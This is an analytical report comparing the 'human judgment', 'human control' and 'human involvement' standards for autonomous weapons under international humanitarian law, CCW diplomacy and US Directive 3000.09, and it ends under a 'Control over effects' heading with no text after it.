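# Whether "human judgment", "human control" and "human involvement" standards permit different autonomous weapons

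## Autonomous weapons, the law that governs them and how to compare the standards

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Some are old and crude, such as landmines, which qualify because the soldier who lays one does not choose who or what will set it off. Others are armed drones that circle over an area and look for an enemy radar. Governments agree that people must keep some part in the use of these weapons, but they describe that part differently, mainly as "judgment", "control" or "involvement". It is unclear whether the choice of word changes which weapons are lawful.

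Diplomats have argued over autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons, including blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them. In September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in which states discuss autonomous weapons, agreed on a text that uses both "control" and "judgment". In November a larger conference of the member states did not go as far as opening treaty negotiations. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave the group until 2028 to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Russia contended that existing law already covers the weapons, and the United States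 preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, wanted binding rules and regretted the result.

No treaty yet makes any of the three standards binding. Armed forces must already follow international humanitarian law (IHL), the general law of armed conflict, which applies to a drone as it does to a rifle.

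### From target profile to strike

Most definitions share the phrase "select and engage". The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons has it, and as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out, the directive sorts weapons by what the human operator does, however simple or sophisticated the technology. The definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is nearly the same. To engage a target is to apply force to it. "Select" is the harder word. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts air-defence radars, makes it easier to see, and Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The process has five steps:

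1. Target profile: before launch, people decide that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assemble a library of their signals and fix how close a match has to be.
2. Activation: an operator launches the drone into a chosen area. The operator need not know where any radar is.
3. Search: the drone circles and listens for radar emissions.
4. Match: its software compares each signal with the library.
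5. Strike: on a confirmed match the drone dives onto the emitter. If the radar stops emitting, the drone breaks off.

People do all of the first two steps and the machine does the rest, so the machine chooses which particular radar to strike. The ICRC describes the same process from the perspective of the user, who does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will occur.

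The ICRC's definition excludes many systems that people loosely call autonomous, such as a missile that locks on to a target a pilot has already picked, a drone that only navigates by itself, or a program that recommends targets to an officer. A weapon can meet the definition without artificial intelligence, as a landmine does. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) includes the point that a weapon can still be autonomous if a person wrote its target profile.

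Small differences in wording can change which weapons a definition covers. That draft covered systems that can identify, select "and" engage a target, whereas a Senate bill before the US Congress in 2026 uses "or" instead. Read literally, "or" brings in a weapon that performs only one of the three tasks, which might include the pilot's missile. It can also be unclear whether a definition goes by what a weapon can do or by what its makers intended it to do. According to a United Nations transcript, the GGE's chair told delegates in September 2026 that the characterisation then under discussion went by capability. That would seem to include a drone that has an autonomous mode, even if its operators normally approve each strike.

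### The rules on attacks and the review of new weapons

Three rules of IHL govern attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out, and the ICRC also considers them customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They also may not attack soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless. Status can change quickly. For example, a hotel may be a military objective while troops sleep in it and a civilian object again once they leave.

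Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must estimate both the harm and the advantage beforehand, and both depend on circumstances, such as who is near the target and what losing it would mean to the enemy that day.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the duty requires more of attackers who can do more.

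A fourth duty applies earlier, when a state studies, develops or buys a weapon. Article 36 of the protocol requires the state to determine whether using the new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The ICRC adds that a new review is needed if the way the weapon works changes, including through machine learning. States outside the protocol do not accept Article 36 as it stands. In the United Nations transcript of the September session, Türkiye, one of these states, said for the record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

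The rules on attacks are hard to apply to autonomous weapons because distinction and proportionality depend on the facts at the moment of the strike, but the last human act may come minutes or hours before. The ICRC holds that the person who activates the weapon must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make will be lawful, whatever triggers the strike, over the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. Nobody could be satisfied of this for a weapon with a vague target profile moving through a city, so the ICRC wants tight limits on targets, area, duration and surroundings.

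### Banning a weapon and limiting its use

A type ban forbids a weapon no matter who has it or where, while a use limit keeps the weapon lawful but forbids some ways of using it. People who say they want to outlaw weapons "without human control" can mean either, so they often misunderstand each other.

International humanitarian law (IHL) restricts both weapons themselves and how they are used. It bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC thinks this ban probably covers a weapon that keeps learning after launch and so applies force in ways its user could not foresee. IHL separately forbids indiscriminate attacks, a rule that applies to each use of a weapon. For example, if a drone's target profile is a type of troop carrier, activating it where the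 user should expect civilian vehicles to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, but activating it over empty ground might be lawful.

A 1980 CCW protocol restricted the use of landmines. States soon found it too weak, and in 1996 they added duties to fence and monitor minefields and limits on how long mines could stay live. In 1997 a large majority of states banned mines that a person sets off instead of restricting them, while anti-vehicle mines stayed lawful under conditions. The 1997 ban depends on what triggers the mine, and none of these rules refers to human judgment, control or involvement.

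The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed something similar for newer weapons, in two additions to the draft then before states. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which excludes a bus that becomes a target only while it carries soldiers. The second addition limits how weapons are used. The first bans some weapons and limits the use of others, because it covers weapons "designed or used" in the forbidden way. It would ban a drone built to hunt people, but a drone that can hunt either people or tanks could still be used against tanks.

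Many states favour a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, but descriptions of the first tier differ. Bode and Watts, scholars of military technology who wrote about loitering munitions in 2023, described it as a ban on systems that users can operate without human control. The ICRC's first tier would ban unpredictable weapons and weapons aimed at people. The Harpy targets radars, which it identifies from a known library of signals, so the ICRC's version would probably leave it lawful under restrictions. Whether the ban Bode and Watts described would cover it depends on what "control" means.

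In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), states reaffirmed that no one may use a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. A government that believes its own weapons can comply in some circumstances can vote for this general rule without giving anything up.

### How to tell whether the word matters

The United States uses the term "human judgment", the United Kingdom uses "human involvement", and the ICRC, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and many states use "human control", often with the qualifier "meaningful". Those who use one term do not always reject the others. In October 2022, seventy states called for "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" in a joint statement cited by the ICRC.

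A fair comparison of standards keeps the weapon and the setting the same. If the Harpy were used over a desert, for example, one standard might prohibit it in all circumstances. Another might allow it under conditions, such as a limit on the area it may search or an operator who can call it off. A third might allow it without added conditions, though its users would still be bound by the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. If two standards would treat every conceivable weapon the same way, their supporters disagree about something other than which weapons are lawful.

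Where the answers differ, the next step is to find out whether the difference comes from the word itself or from one reading of it. It comes from the word itself if every ordinary sense of "control" rules out the weapon while "judgment" could allow it. Readings of the same word can vary widely. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia and Austria both asked for human control but wanted very different policies, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia wanted each state to decide on the form of that control and saw no need for new prohibitions. Austria said that humans must always remain in control and wanted a protocol to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the United States had complained in 2025 that states interpret "human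 control" and similar terms differently, and had said that the group would do better to spell out what IHL requires.

The remaining possibility is a separate rule proposed alongside the word. The ICRC asks for both meaningful human control and a ban on weapons that target people, but a state could write that ban into a treaty about human judgment, and it would bar the same weapons. Counting the ban as an effect of the word "control" would overstate the difference between the two terms.

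### Design, activation and supervision

A standard also has to apply at some point in a weapon's life, and two standards that sound alike can apply at different points.

Design is the first stage, when engineers and procurement officials decide which sensors the weapon carries, what its target profile can contain and whether an operator can communicate with it after launch. A concept note that UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, posted for a meeting on military procurement places two tasks at this stage, specifying how people and machine will interact and carrying out the legal review. The ICRC wants designs that let the user watch the weapon and switch it off in time or, failing that, a mechanism that destroys or disables it. A design requirement can effectively ban a type of weapon, because any weapon without the required feature fails the standard before anyone fires it. This may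 be why such requirements are contentious. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final September text lost its references to design and development after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes.

At activation, a commander decides whether to release the weapon in a given place, for a given time, against a given kind of target. Requirements at this point are mostly limits on use. Lawyers disagree about how much of what the law requires a person can do by then. In his Lieber Institute essay, Sari splits the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one classified. A commander can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but cannot confirm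 that the object a sensor will detect in an hour is a launcher rather than a civilian vehicle. Sari concludes that the machine must perform part of the duty, and that the ICRC's position, taken to its logical end, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC itself does not believe.

The objection is a good one against the claim that a person can complete verification at activation, but it is weaker against the ICRC's practical advice. If the target profile is narrow and nothing else in the area resembles the target, the commander has good grounds to expect that whatever the weapon matches will be a lawful target. Sari also wants the operator to be able to anticipate how the system will perform. The two accounts differ on whether the machine's match counts as carrying out a legal duty or only as a technical event that a human has already judged.

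Supervision covers the time after activation. According to the ICRC, operators who can intervene watch almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, with mines the notorious exception. Supervision helps attackers fulfil their duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. It can also be the greatest military disadvantage of a human standard, because waiting for a person slows the weapon down. Sari mentions the alternative of programming the weapon to break off whenever civilians or civilian objects might come to harm. That needs no operator and fairly little technology, but it would prevent many strikes that a human could lawfully have approved. The ICRC does not accept speed alone as an excuse. The rule on precautions may oblige the attacker to use a slower weapon that a person could stop, if doing so is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians.

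## "Human judgment": what the United States standard requires

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, an internal policy on how the US armed forces develop and use weapons with autonomous functions. The Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a longer version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. Because the directive is policy, not law, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. A weapon must still comply with IHL if it meets the directive, and it could be lawful under IHL without meeting it.

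The directive did not change in 2025. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) still dated the last update to January 2023. President Trump then ordered a new update in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which he signed on June 5. The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until about September 3, and required a review every year. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. Officials, critics and lawmakers have been arguing about the 2023 provisions.

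### The central sentence

The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment ...".

The words "designed to allow" make this a requirement about what the weapon enables, so a weapon can satisfy it even if a careless officer activates it without much thought. That officer would be breaking other rules, since the directive separately requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The military services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment. Officials can check whether a weapon meets the design requirement before anyone has used it in combat, by looking at its design, controls and written procedures.

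The directive requires human judgment over the use of force, not over the machine. A commander using the Harpy, a drone that hunts radars, can decide that an enemy's air-defence radars are lawful targets, that attacking them tonight is worth the risk to anyone nearby, and that the Harpy is a suitable weapon. These are judgments about the use of force, and the commander can make them without steering the drone or knowing which radar it will hit. If the directive required judgment over each target, it would be much harder to use the Harpy in compliance with it, because nobody considers the individual radar before the drone dives onto it.

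The sentence also covers "commanders and operators", so the person exercising judgment need not be the one at the console. An officer who approves a mission hours earlier may supply much of the judgment.

The directive sets no number or minimum for "appropriate levels" of human judgment. Its glossary defines ordinary words such as "operator" and "failure", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment".

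### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive's "select and engage" definition of an autonomous weapon includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which let a person step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The definition is explicitly not limited to supervised weapons, so it also covers those that nobody can stop after activation. The directive regulates such weapons but does not forbid them.

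A semi-autonomous weapon is one whose users intend it to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may perform many tasks by itself, including finding and tracking possible targets, ranking those already selected and timing the shot, but the operator must decide which target or group to attack.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. If an operator knows that a tank column is crossing a valley and fires a missile that will lock on to one of those tanks after launch, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator fires the same missile into the valley to look for any tank of a particular model, it is working as an autonomous weapon, even though the hardware and target profile could be identical. For missiles that lock on after launch, the directive relies on tactics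 and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker will find only what the operator chose.

These definitions can overlap because one depends on what a weapon "can" do and the other on what people intend it to do. A drone with an autonomous mode that its owners have decided not to use seems to fit both. This is already a practical problem. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field. Commanders must get senior approval before switching to some autonomous uses, but that rule restricts only their behaviour and leaves the weapon's capability in place.

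The directive, and therefore its human judgment standard, does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unexploded ordnance, cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles. The exclusion of mines is odd because they meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. This probably matters more in current warfare, since a program that gives a staff officer a list of targets may shape the officer's judgment more than any software inside a drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should expand to include targeting software. The House Armed Services Committee also wants the directive to cover mission planning. One analyst called this a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress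 Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### Limits on time and area

The most concrete operating rule limits when and where a weapon may attack. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

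A Harpy-like drone could comply without a radio link, because the rule doesn't require anyone to stay in contact with the weapon. If its allotted time ran out before it found a radar, it would only have to end the engagement.

The directive also sets no numerical limits on the duration or area of a search. A ten-minute search of one square kilometre and a day-long search of a thousand square kilometres could both satisfy the rule, provided the commander intended them. The larger search might still be unlawful, for example if civilian ships in the area carried similar radars, but that restriction would come from the law of war rather than from this rule.

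Much of the rest of the directive also aims to make the weapon do what its users intended. It defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Developers must reduce the chance of such engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Under the glossary's definition, they do not have to reach the lowest possible risk, which would mean never engaging anything.

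### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

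Before development, reviewers check that the design allows appropriate human judgment in the weapon's planned use and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the design, training and procedures work in practice. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. If the algorithms, mission, targets or environment later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

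Four kinds of weapon skip this process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft, or bases with people on them, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment such as incoming missiles.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again by striking only materiel.
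- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which could include jamming a drone's electronics.

Weapons exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's human judgment requirement and go through the ordinary approval process. None of the exemptions for autonomous weapons covers a weapon that selects people as targets, so a drone built to hunt soldiers would need senior review. This is the closest the directive comes to the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, but the reviewers can still approve such a weapon.

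In cases of urgent military need, any of the three reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver provision covers the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, but it does not mention the requirement that weapons allow appropriate levels of human judgment. A weapon that skipped the review would therefore still have to meet that requirement, although the officials would not have verified that it does.

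Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict these requirements are, or whether officials have ever rejected a weapon for allowing too little human judgment. When reporters asked about the reviews in 2023, the Pentagon would not comment on any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### Judgment without manual control

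Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a Defense Department official's statement that the directive keeps a human operator "in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each strike. No provision requires this, and the directive defines an autonomous weapon as a machine that attacks without such approval, then explains how such a weapon can itself be approved. The Pentagon's Michael Horowitz was more accurate when he said that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

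In a 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction for the UN GGE, the United States argued that people can exercise judgment through the way they design a weapon and plan its use, and that they need not control it by hand. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* summarises human judgment in the US position as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

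The paper also gave a reason for preferring "judgment" to "control". An operator with full control over a weapon might still exercise almost no judgment, pressing the button by reflex every time it recommends a strike. The example shows that approving each strike does not guarantee that anyone has thought about it. It is less helpful in the opposite case, where a commander thinks carefully at noon but the weapon does not strike until six. Whether the commander's judgment still covers the strike depends on how much has changed in those six hours. The paper's general answer is that the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances.

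A US Army War College monograph published in January 2026 argued that policy should define human judgment across the whole engagement. For the Harpy, this would mean settling, at each step from the signal library to the dive, which decisions a person must make, which ones the software may make, and how old a human decision can be when the drone acts on it. The directive's rules on interfaces, testing and time limits already cover parts of this, but the directive never connects them to a definition of judgment. Such a definition would let a reviewer identify the step at which judgment was missing. It would probably have to differ by type of weapon, because a rule about the age of decisions that suits a drone circling for hours could be useless for a gun that shoots down missiles in seconds.

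### The criticism that the standard is elastic

Critics have complained for years about this vagueness, which lets a government call almost any level of human judgment appropriate. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks and found that the revision had not radically changed the 2012 policy. Liang makes the narrower point that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition.

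The United States replied in the 2018 paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and every battle. The right level can even differ between functions of the same weapon. On this view, a torpedo in open ocean should not have to meet the same standard of judgment as a drone over a town.

This answers the demand for one fixed level of human judgment, but it doesn't explain why there should be no minimum. Many flexible legal standards still rule out some conduct. Drivers must take "reasonable care", which varies with the road and the weather, but courts have decided so many cases in public that people have a fair idea of what falls short. The Pentagon's reviewers may have built up a similar body of decisions, but those decisions are not public, so outsiders can't use them to learn what the standard requires.

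### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 contract dispute tested what the policy rules out. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that on February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it.

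Directive 3000.09 includes a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which is evidence that it does not bar fully autonomous ones. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is weaker evidence. If the directive already barred such weapons, Anthropic's safeguard on weapons would not have restricted the Pentagon any further, so the dispute suggests that the department wanted to keep the option open. But officials also objected to a supplier setting any limits on military operations, and they might have refused a redundant clause on principle.

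The dispute also showed the difference between law and policy. A contract that allows "any lawful use" is limited by the law, and the directive is not a law. If the Pentagon loosened the directive, a use that policy had previously blocked would become available under the same contract, while Anthropic's safeguard would have stayed the same.

Judges have since ruled on the sanctions without needing to interpret "human judgment". In September, a federal appeals court accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). A California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

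### What a weapon would have to be like to fail

A drone would clearly fail the directive if it kept hunting for targets past its time limit or drifted out of its area, and could neither stop itself nor contact its operator. So would a weapon whose display left trained operators unsure whether it was armed, because the directive requires clear feedback on status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

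A weapon that kept learning after launch would probably fail the standard too. Its makers would have to show that it works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to fool it, which would be very hard if its target profile could change in flight. The weapon might pass if they could prove that the changes would stay within narrow bounds.

The standard is less clear about a drone that nobody can recall. The directive allows autonomous weapons without operator supervision, which suggests that recall is optional. But weapons that use AI must also follow the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Read strictly, this principle would exclude an AI-guided drone with no link to its operator and no way of shutting itself down. An older drone that only compares radar signals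 with a stored library might not count as using AI, in which case the principle would not apply, even though its operator could not recall it either.

The weapon that worries people most is a reliable machine that a commander sends out for a month, over a whole region, to attack whatever enemy forces it finds. Its makers have tested it thoroughly, and it does what the commander intended, stays inside the region and stops on the last day. Apart from the law of war, almost the only ground for rejecting it under the directive is that one decision a month is not an "appropriate" level of judgment. Reviewers could reasonably read the directive that way, but they could also approve the weapon without contradicting the text.

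The weapons that clearly fail the standard are mostly ones no competent commander would want anyway, because they are unpredictable or hard to stop. The directive sets quite demanding requirements for reliability, but it lets three officials decide how much a reliable weapon may appropriately do by itself.

### Attempts to rewrite the standard

The update Trump ordered could tighten or loosen the standard. His memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and does not use the phrase "human judgment", but it requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. If the Pentagon wrote that requirement into the directive for every AI-enabled weapon, drones without a link to their operators might have more trouble meeting the standard than they do now. Gallego (2026), a US senator, feared that the update would loosen the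 standard, and wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what would protect troops and allies if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to define the phrase by statute. Its draft defence bill, approved on June 10, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", a stronger requirement than designing weapons that allow them to exercise it. According to Liang, the draft would also require weapons to permit supervision by human operators, include some way to intervene or terminate, have a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of how they selected their targets. The bill would also write the review process into law.

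A drone that nobody can contact after launch could satisfy the 2023 directive but would probably fail under the Senate text. Both use the words "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the difference would come entirely from the conditions the senators attached to them. Under the House committee's version, the Pentagon would have to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but it would have more discretion. Liang thought it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions.

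## "Human control": three readings, from approving each strike to limiting effects

Many governments and campaigners ask for human control over autonomous weapons. How strict that standard is depends on what people have to control, although the word sounds stricter than the American "judgment". It can mean approval, where a person authorises each target before the weapon strikes. It can mean supervision, where a person watches the weapon and can stop it. Or it can mean control over effects, where users can anticipate and limit what the weapon will do in a given attack, whether or not they can reach it after activation.

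No autonomous weapon can satisfy a rule that a person must approve each target, because a weapon that waits for that approval is not autonomous by the usual definition. Many autonomous weapons could satisfy a rule that limits their effects. Two governments can therefore both call for human control even though one wants a total ban and the other is describing what its armed forces already do.

### The organisation behind the phrase

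The British non-governmental organisation Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The full version was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". In a background paper for the Geneva talks, Article 36 (2016) argued that some human control is necessary because people broadly reject a machine that applies force with none at all. It argued that this control must be substantial because someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding the situation, does not really control anything.

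The United States later used the same example, of a person who merely presses a button, to argue for "judgment" and against "control". The example is an objection to the word "control" on its own, but Article 36 had added "meaningful" to exclude such cases.

Critics called "meaningful" vague. Article 36 agreed that states still had to define it, but replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would need defining too. It cared more about the word "attacks". In IHL, an attack is the unit of military action about which commanders make legal judgments. One attack can include several strikes on several objects, but it needs some boundary in space, time or purpose. Without such a boundary, a commander could treat a month of strikes across a whole region as a single attack and approve it once, based on its broad expected results, even if some of the strikes would be unlawful if judged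 individually. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would encourage armed forces to stretch the concept in this way, so it argued that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human legal judgment.

Human Rights Watch counted at least nine states that referred to human control at the Geneva meeting in 2014 and at least 27 a year later. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported control over individual attacks in 2014. They could support it without deciding what a person has to do during an attack. The Czech Republic, which also supported the idea, said that working this out was the hard part.

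### Approval of each target

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) comes close to the approval reading. It calls for human control over the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks, and for a ban on weapons that lack such control. It does not explicitly say that a person must approve every target, but its arguments require something similar. For example, it argues that empathy can restrain killing only if people control "whom to target and when to fire". The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of academics, proposed minimum standards in 2014 that require more than clicking to approve an attack. People would have to take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and what else the attack might harm.

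The best argument for having a person approve each strike concerns strikes on people. The ICRC's December 2025 position paper points out that a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands can look, to a sensor, much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon. There is also no single agreed sign of surrender, since some states take a white flag to mean surrender and others take it as a request to talk. Somebody who looks at the soldier just before the strike has a fair chance of understanding the gesture, but somebody who activated a drone an hour earlier has none. Human Rights Watch adds that machines cannot comprehend the value of a life, and that a court can punish a commander who chose the target.

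These reasons are much weaker for an incoming missile, which cannot surrender.

Human Rights Watch finds a precedent in the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The treaty does not prohibit mines that a soldier detonates by remote control after assessing the situation, so states have at least once made the law depend on a human decision about each explosion. But the treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, even though nobody approves their explosions, so it is a better precedent for requiring approval of strikes on people than of all strikes.

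Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Washington think tank, object that standards like ICRAC's are too idealised for real warfare. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire at missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person pressing a button for each target, and these had raised few legal questions over several decades. They argue that a definition that outlaws such weapons will not win states over and will miss whatever is new about autonomy. This is a strong argument about what states will accept but a less conclusive one about what they should accept, since armies had also used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them.

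One reply is to keep approval as the general rule and negotiate exceptions. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, proposed this in 2021. They use a scale with five levels of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
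3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the strike.
4. Software selects and strikes targets while a person supervises and can veto.
5. Software selects and strikes targets within a mission that people planned, and nobody takes any further part.

Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed internationally on an exception, so approving the software's single suggestion would not satisfy the default. Each exception would depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. States might accept level 4 for a system that only defends against objects such as shells, and level 3 for targets that people had chosen during planning, because the operator would only need to confirm that nothing relevant had changed. Weapons that learn, swarm or search for a long time would need control closer to levels 1 and 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider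 level 5 incompatible with meaningful control, unless the time and area are so small that the choice of target can still be reliably traced to a person.

The scheme permits the accepted defensive weapons, but only after states negotiate an exception for each type. If states adopted it under the CCW's consensus rule, one government could block an exception that a rival's air defence depended on, so military powers have a reason to reject the default. Commanders often cannot predict how a complex weapon will behave in a disorderly battle, so Amoroso and Tamburrini defend the default as a precaution. They would rather have strict control apply to a new weapon that the treaty doesn't mention than let each state decide how to control it.

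### Supervision and the power to stop

A supervision rule lets the weapon choose and strike targets by itself, as long as a person can follow what it is doing and stop it in time. ICRAC's standards also require a commander who has full awareness of the target area and can react to any change since the attack was planned, and a rapid means of suspending or aborting the attack.

Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that "judgment" seemed to aim at the same idea as "control", but that "control" was more likely to ensure that people could reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. But in January 2026 it asked states to prohibit systems that inherently lack "meaningful human control, or context-appropriate human judgment and control", and said that the substance was more important than the specific term. Both phrases contain "control", though, so this does not show that it would accept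 "judgment" alone.

The legal argument for supervision starts from the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC infers from this duty that instructions given in advance are never sufficient precautions alone. Article 36 argues on practical grounds that information about a place gets less accurate with time, people come and go, and the commander may no longer want the attack that seemed sensible at the start.

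Governments argued about supervision in September 2026, when the GGE discussed a requirement that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in practice for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Israel similarly thought that treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept invited people to read it as ongoing control over the weapon.

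Horowitz and Scharre object more broadly that a universal duty to keep every weapon stoppable would outlaw most of the projectiles in history. A thrown stone can't be recalled, and only modern technology lets commanders abort some weapons in flight. Amoroso and Tamburrini, by contrast, doubt supervision because it may achieve too little. People tend to trust machines too much, especially when their only task is to override choices the machine has already made, and as weapons get faster, the supervisor may have no real chance to intervene.

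Supporters can answer Singapore by making the requirement conditional. Article 36 says that a capacity for timely intervention may be necessary for a system that operates over a longer period, so a weapon that finishes in seconds might not need it. The ICRC asks for supervision and the ability to intervene "to the maximum extent feasible" and, where that is not feasible, for the weapon to be able to destroy or neutralise itself. An early model is a 1907 Hague convention that limited how long a weapon could remain dangerous after human control ended. It allowed unanchored contact mines at sea only if they became harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them.

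The word "feasible" leaves a loophole, because a government could buy a drone without a radio link and then say that its operators cannot feasibly stop it. The duty to take precautions may require an attacker to use a weapon that can be stopped instead, but only if the attacker has one available. Much therefore still depends on what governments decide to build and buy.

### Control over effects

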